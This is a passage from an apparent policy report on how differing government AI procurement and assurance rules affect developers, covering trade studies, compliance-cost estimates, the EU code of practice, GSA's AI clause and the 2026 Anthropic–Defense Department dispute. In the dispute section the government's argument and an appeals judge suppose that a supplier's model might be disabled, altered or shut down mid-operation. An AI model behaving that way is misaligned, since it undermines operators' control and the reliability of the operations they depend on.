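The pattern of these effects is more believable than their sizes. The tenfold rise probably reflects how little the members traded in those industries beforehand, as Chen and Mattoo acknowledge. It is also odd that outsiders gained more than members from open recognition. When Chen and Mattoo controlled for how close each pair of countries had become in general, the average gain to members from open recognition fell from 89 to 38 per cent, while the gain from harmonisation rose from 32 to 58 per cent. The loss to outsiders from restrictive agreements grew. Chen and Mattoo also found that governments had tended to make agreements where trade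 was growing slowly, not where it was already booming, and correcting for this hardly changed the results.

Harmonisation affected outsiders differently because it let a firm serve the whole region after meeting one standard, but also made the standard stricter in countries that had been lax. Developing countries' exports to European countries that already had strict standards rose by about 5 per cent, while their exports to countries that had to tighten their standards fell by about 22 per cent. Rich outsiders gained in both groups of countries. The published version, *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008), concludes more cautiously that harmonisation may reduce excluded countries' exports, especially to markets that raised their standards.

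In a later column on EU–US trade talks, Mattoo cites an estimate that African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe may have fallen by as much as $670 million after the EU harmonised its food safety limits on aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. Eight member states had tightened their limits drastically as a result.

The findings of *Trade effects of regional standards liberalization* (Baller 2007), a World Bank working paper, partly match these, with one important difference. Recognition of testing had a strong positive effect on trade between partners. Harmonisation had a negligible effect for the members themselves but a large positive one for excluded rich countries, and excluded developing countries did not seem to benefit. The two studies therefore support recognition more firmly than harmonisation, at least for the countries that sign. The paper also found that agreements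 did much more to help new firms start exporting than to increase the sales of existing exporters, as one would expect if the main burden is a fixed cost of entry.

Voluntary standards seem to matter too. Schmidt and Steingress (2022), economists at the French and Canadian central banks, estimate in *No double standards* that harmonised product standards contributed up to 13 per cent of the growth in global trade.

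For AI, the most useful warning concerns rules of origin. Suppose the United States and the European Union accepted each other's AI evaluations, but only for models developed in one or the other. A Canadian or South Korean developer would still need both evaluations, while its American and European competitors would need only one. The agreement would not change the developer's costs, but it would leave the developer worse off against those competitors. Given GSA's preference for American models, American negotiators would be tempted to include such a clause.

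The comparison with goods is limited because a toy maker pays for better materials in every toy, while an AI developer pays for most of its evidence once, however many customers it has. Common requirements should therefore help AI suppliers with many customers even more than they helped exporters of machinery. A stricter common requirement should burden suppliers with few customers most, wherever they are based.

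### Regulatory differences in services

Most AI suppliers sell a service, so services trade may be a closer comparison. In the OECD's *STRI* (2016), named after the organisation's Services Trade Restrictiveness Index, the economist Hildegunn Nordås tried to measure how far 42 countries' rules differ. On each of a long list of questions, such as whether most of a company's directors must live in the country, a pair of countries scored 0 if their answers matched and 1 if they differed. The typical pair's weighted average was about 0.26.

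Nordås then compared these scores with services exports between 2011 and 2013, using 52,699 observations. A score lower by 0.05 was associated with about 2.5 per cent more exports on average. The difference was around 13 per cent between open economies, but only about 3 per cent between fairly restrictive ones. Between the most restrictive countries, more similar rules were associated with less trade. If a country bars foreign accountants from practising, they gain nothing from the similarity of its other rules.

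Nordås estimated that an average level of regulatory difference between two open economies costs the equivalent of 20 to 75 per cent of the value of the service. The range is wide because it depends on how strongly trade responds to costs, which economists do not agree on. For computer services alone, one version of the index implied about 8 per cent more exports for every 0.05 of extra similarity, but the other gave an estimate that chance could easily explain.

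These are correlations, and the rules date from 2014, slightly later than the trade they are meant to explain. The index covers areas such as foreign ownership, visas and professional licences, but includes very little on software testing. It supports the claims that divergence reduces trade and that removing outright barriers makes the remaining differences matter more. It can't be used to calculate how much a supplier would spend to comply with both a Canadian impact assessment and a GSA clause.

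### What compliance with AI rules costs

Estimates of what the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will cost differ, and all are forecasts because most of those duties do not apply yet. The new start date for standalone systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4 per cent. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a higher estimate, by Laurer and colleagues, of up to 17 per cent of a system's total cost. The 17 per cent figure applies to a company that had done none of the required work before the law.

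*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* adds that selling in several jurisdictions would raise the percentage. Under the cost formula, the increase depends on how much compliance work the supplier can reuse. If five jurisdictions each imposed the full 17 per cent, the supplier would pay 85 per cent of the system's cost with no reuse and 34 per cent if it could reuse three-quarters of the work. The paper argues that software should take over compliance work from people, so a high estimate of the cost of human compliance work supports its argument.

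In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, produced a larger estimate, calculating that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Much of the gap with the Commission's estimate comes from one item. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that the think tank included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff called this misleading because most companies that make AI systems already have one.

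Both sides had an interest in their answer, since the Commission was trying to get its proposal through and the think tank is part of ITIF, which has technology companies among its funders. They disagree about who the typical supplier is. A maker of medical devices has had a quality system for years, while a start-up with twelve employees may not have one.

Estimates for small firms mostly come from industry or from people with a solution to offer. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article against the Act, cites an estimate of €300,000 a year from the German AI Association, which represents AI companies. The estimate is made up of more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The consultancy Intellera (2022) built on the Commission's supporting study to estimate costs for small and medium-sized firms. According to a summary on the EU's Digital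 Skills and Jobs Platform, it used four scenarios, the first applying a standard cost formula to a modelled firm.

A proposal on Futurium, a discussion site run by the European Commission, estimates that reusable compliance evidence would save a small firm €4,000 to €8,000 a year. The estimate comes from people who want Europe to adopt their own system for reusing evidence. Their EU-wide total of €170 million to €565 million a year implies that between 42,000 and 71,000 small firms would use it. That is a lot of firms for duties that apply only to certain AI systems, and if fewer firms need the evidence, the total falls in proportion.

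*SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to Canadian rules, comes closest to measuring compliance across several jurisdictions. It includes data from 15 organisations: five federal bodies, five provincial bodies and five companies that operate in several provinces. Organisations that dealt with each jurisdiction separately took three to four weeks per jurisdiction, or 12 to 16 weeks per system for an average of four jurisdictions. They spent 192 to 256 hours of staff time on a system of medium complexity. Those without enough in-house expertise also paid $45,000 to $75,000 per system for outside help.

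The documents for different jurisdictions overlapped by 60 to 70 per cent, although their structure and terminology differed. This is one of the few real figures available for comparison with r. If organisations could reuse all of the overlapping material, four assessments would take about as long as two, or six to nine weeks in total. The saving would probably be smaller, because someone still has to rearrange the text and check that terms like "risk" mean the same thing in both forms. Organisations also missed an average of 15 per cent of the requirements, partly because of inconsistencies between their documents, so divergence reduced compliance as well as adding work.

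A high baseline helps the case for *SCITUS*, whose framework is meant to reduce these burdens. Its estimate that an organisation with ten or more systems faces a yearly cost above $500,000 looks stretched. Ten systems at $45,000 to $75,000 each would reach that level every year only if the organisation bought outside help for every system every year, and routine maintenance takes just 40 to 60 hours a year per system. The sample of fifteen organisations is also too small to represent a whole country, and it provides little evidence about companies that sell to governments on different continents.

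Other claims about cost include no estimate. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) asserts that duplicative and potentially conflicting standards and compliance schemes raise the cost of doing business. The chamber represents companies that would save money if governments agreed, and it wants public buyers to use market-driven standards instead of their own requirements. The assertion is almost certainly true, since doing something twice costs more than doing it once, but a finance ministry can't tell from it whether the extra cost is €5,000 or €5 million.

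Part of the cost is finding out what the rules are. A supplier can spend weeks on this and then learn that it has nothing to file. Faveri and colleagues, whose research had funding from Google's charitable arm, write that companies are unsure which frameworks to follow, whether state and provincial rules apply to them, and which firms to hire to check their compliance.

None of these estimates isolates the cost of purchasing criteria. Current contract terms mostly require documents, and suppliers can reuse a system card for any number of governments, so the cost of divergence in AI contracts is probably close to the $5 million end of the invented example. That cost would rise sharply towards $21 million if several governments required independent tests and each accepted results only from its own laboratories. Differences between AI statutes may already cost suppliers more than differences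 between contract terms.

### Large developers and small suppliers

A given compliance cost is a greater burden for a developer with a smaller budget. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that leading models cost about $100 million to train and that some then in training would cost closer to $1 billion. The $16 million gap between full reuse and none in the invented example is 16 per cent of the smaller training budget and 1.6 per cent of the larger one. A developer would notice that cost but would be unlikely to abandon a large market over it.

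The proportions are much worse for a small supplier. The EU classes a firm as small if its turnover or balance sheet is at most €10 million, and as micro if either is at most €2 million, with limits on staff as well. The German AI Association's figure of €300,000 a year would be 3 per cent of turnover for a firm with €10 million in sales and 15 per cent for a firm with €2 million. If the Commission's estimate is right, the smaller firm would pay under 1 per cent of its turnover for one new system.

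Large companies can also reuse more of their compliance evidence. The Futurium proposal points out that large platforms have spent years building internal systems for storing and reusing it, and small firms usually have not. So a small firm may have a lower r as well as a smaller turnover. If two firms each needed a $100,000 evaluation for each of five buyers, and one could reuse 80 per cent of it while the other could reuse 40 per cent, the first would pay $180,000 and the second $340,000, excluding paperwork costs.

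Some economists see a benefit in fixed costs of this kind. Macedoni and Weinberger (2020), in *Quality Misallocation, Trade, and Regulations*, model regulation as a fixed cost that every firm must pay to sell in a country. The cost drives out low-quality firms and shifts production towards better ones, which can make the economy more efficient. This argument works for a single well-chosen requirement, but less well for the fifth repetition of the same test, since the supplier has already shown its quality in the first four. In AI, the cost may also drive out a firm that is small because it serves hospitals in one region, even if its product is no worse.

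Many small suppliers will never pay the cost of divergence because they sell to only one government. Surveys of compliance costs cover firms that went ahead with bidding in a second country, but miss those that looked at its requirements and decided not to bid. Baller found that recognition mainly helped new exporters, which suggests that this group could be large. A government could find out by asking companies that downloaded its tender documents but did not bid.

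Large developers have more reason to worry about time. If five governments each took 12 weeks to test a model and worked one after another, the last would finish after 60 weeks, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. Testing in parallel would avoid this delay, but the developer would need enough engineers to support five teams of testers at once, and no government could read the others' results before starting. The formula has no term for delay, and no published estimate for AI includes its cost.

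## How developers respond when governments' requirements differ

A developer that faces several different sets of requirements can meet all of them, meet some, walk away, or try to change them. The claim that divergence weakens the pressure on developers is a claim about which of these they choose. It has four steps:

1. Selling to each additional government costs more when governments ask for different evidence.
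2. No single government buys enough to justify that cost.
3. Developers therefore refuse contracts, make separate versions of their products, or lobby for weaker requirements.
4. Developers then put less effort into safety than they would have under one common requirement.

Differing requirements raise costs when suppliers can reuse little of their assurance evidence. How developers respond depends on how much each government's business is worth to them and on what they would have done without the requirements.

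### Small buyers, large buyers and weak common rules

Suppose Norland, Estmark and Osterland each offer a developer a contract with a margin of $3 million before assurance costs. Producing the evidence for one criterion costs $7 million. The table adds a fourth case, with a single larger buyer.

| Buyers and criteria | Total margin ($m) | Cost of meeting every criterion ($m) | Developer's choice |
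|---|---|---|---|
| Three buyers, one common criterion | 9 | 7 | Meets it |
| Three buyers, unrelated criteria | 9 | 21 | Meets none |
| Three buyers, a shared part costing 6.5 and 0.5 specific to each | 9 | 8 | Meets all three |
| One buyer with a margin of 10 | 10 | 7 | Meets it |

If the governments' criteria are unrelated, the developer would spend $7 million to earn $3 million on each contract, so it declines all three. The governments get no evidence, although together they offered more than enough to pay for one evaluation.

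They can avoid this without adopting identical criteria. If the shared part cost $6.5 million, each government could add up to about $0.8 million of its own requirements and the developer would still accept. By the earlier cost formula, the developer must be able to reuse about 86 per cent of a $7 million evaluation for each later buyer. The Canadian data in *SCITUS* showed an overlap of 60 to 70 per cent between jurisdictions' documents. At 65 per cent, the developer's bill would be $11.9 million, so it would decline. If each contract were worth $4 million instead of $3 million, the developer would earn $12 million, just enough for it to accept. Small governments can therefore get evidence by buying more as well as by aligning their requirements more closely.

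The small buyers also depend on one another. If Osterland cancels its project, the other two offer $6 million between them, which does not cover even a common criterion.

A buyer worth $10 million doesn't have this problem, and harmonisation could leave it worse off. Suppose its criterion costs $7 million to meet. The three small governments share an easier criterion that costs $2 million, and evidence that meets the strict one also meets theirs. The developer does the strict evaluation, sells to all four and keeps $12 million. If all four agree on the easier criterion, the developer spends $2 million and keeps $17 million, but the large buyer loses the stricter evidence. The developer would gain nothing if all four adopted the strict criterion, so when companies ask governments for common rules, it matters which rule they mean.

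The weakest step in the argument is the last, that a developer that refuses contracts will do less for safety. Suppose the developer already spends $5 million on testing for its own reasons, and each of the three governments accepts that work but asks for a different extra test costing $2 million. Each contract then brings in $3 million for $2 million of extra work, so the developer takes all three and spends $11 million on testing, compared with $7 million under a single criterion. Divergence increases testing here, though some of it may find nothing new.

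However, few people can run evaluations of frontier models, and repeating one for another ministry takes weeks away from their work on the next model. The example also includes only one developer. If rivals are willing to meet Estmark's criterion, a developer that refuses will lose the contract to one of them, and Estmark may get its evidence from that rival.

### Signing, partly signing and refusing the European code

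The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides the best record of many developers responding to the same text, though it isn't a procurement criterion. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the code, published that July, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers only the most capable models. That chapter requires their providers to write a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, have independent outsiders evaluate the model.

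By the start of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either.

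Cost is a poor explanation for why Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only part of it. Both could afford the paperwork, and a company that doesn't sign still has to show compliance with the Act some other way and faces the same maximum fine. xAI's partial signature suggests that it objected to parts of the code, mainly those on copyright, rather than to producing safety evidence for Europe.

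Refusing to sign the code is also a poor measure of safety effort. Meta published its own framework for severe risks in February 2025, five months before it rejected the code. Most of the companies that signed had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already done so in 2023. Much of the code's safety chapter therefore covered work these companies had already started, and outside evaluation was the more demanding addition. California's SB 53 also requires a published framework, so a developer can reuse much of one document for both. Frontier developers are probably closer to the case where requirements overlap heavily than to the one where they are unrelated.

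### Late products and separate versions

Developers rarely abandon a market as large as the European Union, but they do delay launches there. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features in the EU because of the bloc's competition rules for large platforms, and it released them on iPhones there about five months after the US release. The same month, Meta postponed the European launch of its assistant after the Irish data protection regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. It launched a limited version in March 2025.

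Meta also said in July 2024 that it would not release in the EU its models that handle both images and text, because it considered regulators there unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied the image models to people and companies based in the EU, though they could still use finished products that contained them. A firm based in the EU therefore could not build a system for its own government on these models. This is the clearest example here of the behaviour the argument predicts, but data protection law caused it, and no buyer had asked for safety evidence.

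Companies also commonly do the opposite and adopt one policy for the whole world. Crum points to Apple and Google, which applied the EU's data protection standards to their global markets. Microsoft extended the main European privacy rights to its consumer customers everywhere in 2018. That spring, by contrast, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them beyond the reach of the new European law. Facebook earned its money from personal data and would have given up more by extending the rules, whereas Microsoft mostly sold software. Companies that face the same strict rule can therefore respond in opposite ways, depending on what it would cost them to apply it in the rest of the world.

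OpenAI has made both regional and worldwide changes. In March 2023, it blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It reopened the service four weeks later with an age check and a form for Europeans who objected to the use of their data. Days before the reopening, it gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. The Italian order was at most part of the reason for that setting, since business customers had wanted something similar.

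Making separate versions of a model for governments is quite practical. Since March 2025 Anthropic has supplied American national security users with "Claude Gov", dedicated models with fewer usage restrictions than the commercial product. One condition for the Brussels effect is non-divisibility, meaning that it is impractical to make different versions for different markets. This condition therefore looks weaker for AI than one might expect from the cost of training a frontier model.

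### What suppliers told the General Services Administration

Companies can object to a procurement criterion before it takes effect. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft of its AI clause, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

The main complaint was that the draft gave companies duties they could not carry out. Nvidia argued that the rule would shut out publishers of open models, because contractors had to pass its terms down to whoever made the model, and these publishers have no dealings with the government and may never see its data. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and questioned GSA's authority to write one for the whole government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government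 Procurement, an association of contractors, said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force a developer to disclose the intermediate steps behind an answer. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts.

That warning resembles the refusal in the argument, but it has little to do with differences between countries. The companies objected to being liable for things they could not control, and they would have objected even if every government had adopted GSA's draft. A common rule brings savings, but it also spreads any defects to every government that adopts it.

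The changes in the October clause show that their lobbying partly worked. GSA also listened to people who were not suppliers. Will found that the final definition of the government's "usage context", which determines what data a contractor must protect, uses nearly the same questions as a test Tillipman proposed at a July listening session. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the public-sector market.

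GSA gave up most of the neutrality language, which few people on either side thought workable, but kept its right to test models, so it is hard to call the result a loss of safety. The clause is too new for anyone to tell whether bidders have left.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In the most important procurement dispute of 2026, the buyer wanted a developer to remove limits. This conflicts with the argument about divergence, which assumes that buyers push for more safety than developers would choose.

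According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

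In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its training and testing did not show Claude to be reliable enough for autonomous killing. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The department held that elected officials and the law should decide what the military does, and that a supplier should not have a veto. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

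At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March.

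Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude within days. One business partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to raise concerns. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

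Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The department had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could, since Anthropic has no access to a model once the department has installed it. She also noted that the government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The department was still "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

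The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. Commanders have good reason to worry when someone outside the chain of command attaches conditions to a tool they depend on, even if nobody has shown that this supplier could act on them.

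Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to a law firm's April summary on JD Supra, *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*, it keeps Claude out of Defense Department work on covered national security systems, but companies can otherwise do business with both Anthropic and the military.

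The dispute separates two kinds of leverage that the simple example treats as one. A government can decline to buy, which here put at most $200 million at stake, and it can try to stop others from buying, which by Anthropic's estimate put at least ten times as much at stake. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs. If the ruling stands, a government buyer will be able to press a developer much harder, in either direction, than the size of its contracts implies.

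Anthropic kept the last two limits despite that pressure, though ordinary bargaining had already removed most of the others. The department needed Anthropic's agreement less because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told the company that its competitors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. When several developers sell similar models, a buyer who wants fewer limits or more evidence needs only one of them to agree.

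Assurance played a surprisingly small part in the dispute. The department and outside cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before operational use, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. The government never explained in its record why such testing could not have caught the hidden changes it feared. The dispute may also make suppliers less candid. A useful model card includes what a model is not ready to do, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly an admission of that kind. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

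The "any lawful use" term also harmonised requirements on a weaker rule, at least if one regards a developer's limits as a safeguard. Hegseth's order set a single term for all suppliers, replacing terms negotiated with each one. In March, GSA's first draft clause contained a very similar licence for any lawful government purpose, which would have extended the idea to many civilian agencies, but GSA dropped it by June. If defence and civilian agencies had been required to use the same clause, the civilian agencies might not have been able to drop it.

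### Reasons to keep requirements different

Nobody yet knows which assurance requirements work, so a common rule adopted now would lock in today's guesses. Experimentalist governance lets governments converge later on requirements that have proved effective, or keep different ones where their circumstances differ. Crum thinks it fits the AI Act better than the Brussels effect does.

Different tests can also catch more faults. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault and each of three governments uses a test with a 50 per cent chance of finding it. If the tests are independent, at least one will find the fault 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if all three governments use the same test. Real tests overlap, so the gain would be smaller, and it disappears if the government that finds the fault keeps quiet or the developer refuses to take three tests. Governments could keep most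 of the benefit by sharing the expensive preparation, such as access to the model and the software for running tests, and varying the questions.

A single standard gives anyone who wants to manipulate the rules only one target. The Dual_EC_DRBG affair showed how a suspect method could pass from an American standard into an international one. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes governments that use AI rules to promote their national interests and companies that try to capture those rules. Several separate standards are harder to capture, although a company may need to capture only one if other governments copy it. Crum notes that American objections to the EU's digital rules and pressure from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act. A developer with a sympathetic government at home can therefore lobby abroad without refusing any contracts.

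Lancieri's central point is that governments face a trade-off between fragmentation and regulatory arbitrage, in which companies arrange their business to fall under the easiest rules. If Estmark insists on its own tests, suppliers pay for testing twice. If it accepts Norland's and Osterland's results, an arrangement called mutual recognition, suppliers will take their models to whichever laboratory is most lenient. Lancieri expects governments to respond by harmonising rules within groups of countries with similar interests, but thinks the stakes and the differences between countries will also push them towards isolation.

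A developer gains nothing by moving its headquarters to avoid procurement criteria, because they apply to the sale wherever the developer is based. It can more easily turn to another buyer or another contract, as the companies that threatened to leave GSA's contracts understood. A government whose agencies set very different terms may lose more leverage to developers choosing among those agencies than to competition from abroad.

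Complying with strict rules can also bring in enough business to cover its cost. Crum argues that companies need regulation partly because they cannot vouch for their own AI convincingly, so an approval that customers trust has commercial value. In the earlier example, the small buyer Norland offers a contract worth $3 million, but meeting its criterion costs $7 million. If Norland's approval also wins the developer $5 million of business from banks, the total is $8 million and the developer complies for Norland alone. California's green-building rules had a similar effect on private builders, but the effect is less certain for AI.

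On balance, differing requirements do the least harm among large buyers, whose criteria developers will meet anyway, and the most among small buyers with unrelated demands. A country with a modest AI budget gives up little by accepting someone else's test method, and gains a good chance that developers will provide a result. The United States or the European Union would lose more by agreeing to a weaker rule than its suppliers would save in fees.

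### What developers did because governments were buying

Procurement explains a developer's conduct only if a developer with no government customers would have acted differently. Signing the EU code fails this test because the AI Act applies even to a model sold only to banks. The product delays fail it too. The published safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, made under scrutiny from governments, the press and the companies' own staff, and later became legal duties.

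Before the dispute, Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance and obtained FedRAMP authorisation for some of the most sensitive unclassified work. Hardly any company would do this without government customers, and it is the strongest example in this field of assurance produced by government purchasing rules. These checks show that a supplier can protect secrets, but they reveal little about how its model behaves.

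Procurement also explains why Anthropic agreed to drop some restrictions in the negotiations, but not why it refused to drop the last two. Anthropic said that giving way would betray its founding purpose, and a reputation for holding firm may also be worth money. The government noted in court that the company's valuation had risen during the dispute, while Judge Lin thought the rise reflected her order restoring its business. We can't test either explanation on one company in one year.

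It will be even harder to tell why companies carry out the audits that six of them promised under the White House Accord. No contract requires these audits, but the companies made the promise to a president whose agencies buy AI and had recently shown that they could punish a supplier for refusing them. If a developer that sells nothing to the federal government hired an auditor, that would be better evidence that reputation or the prospect of a law leads companies to do so.
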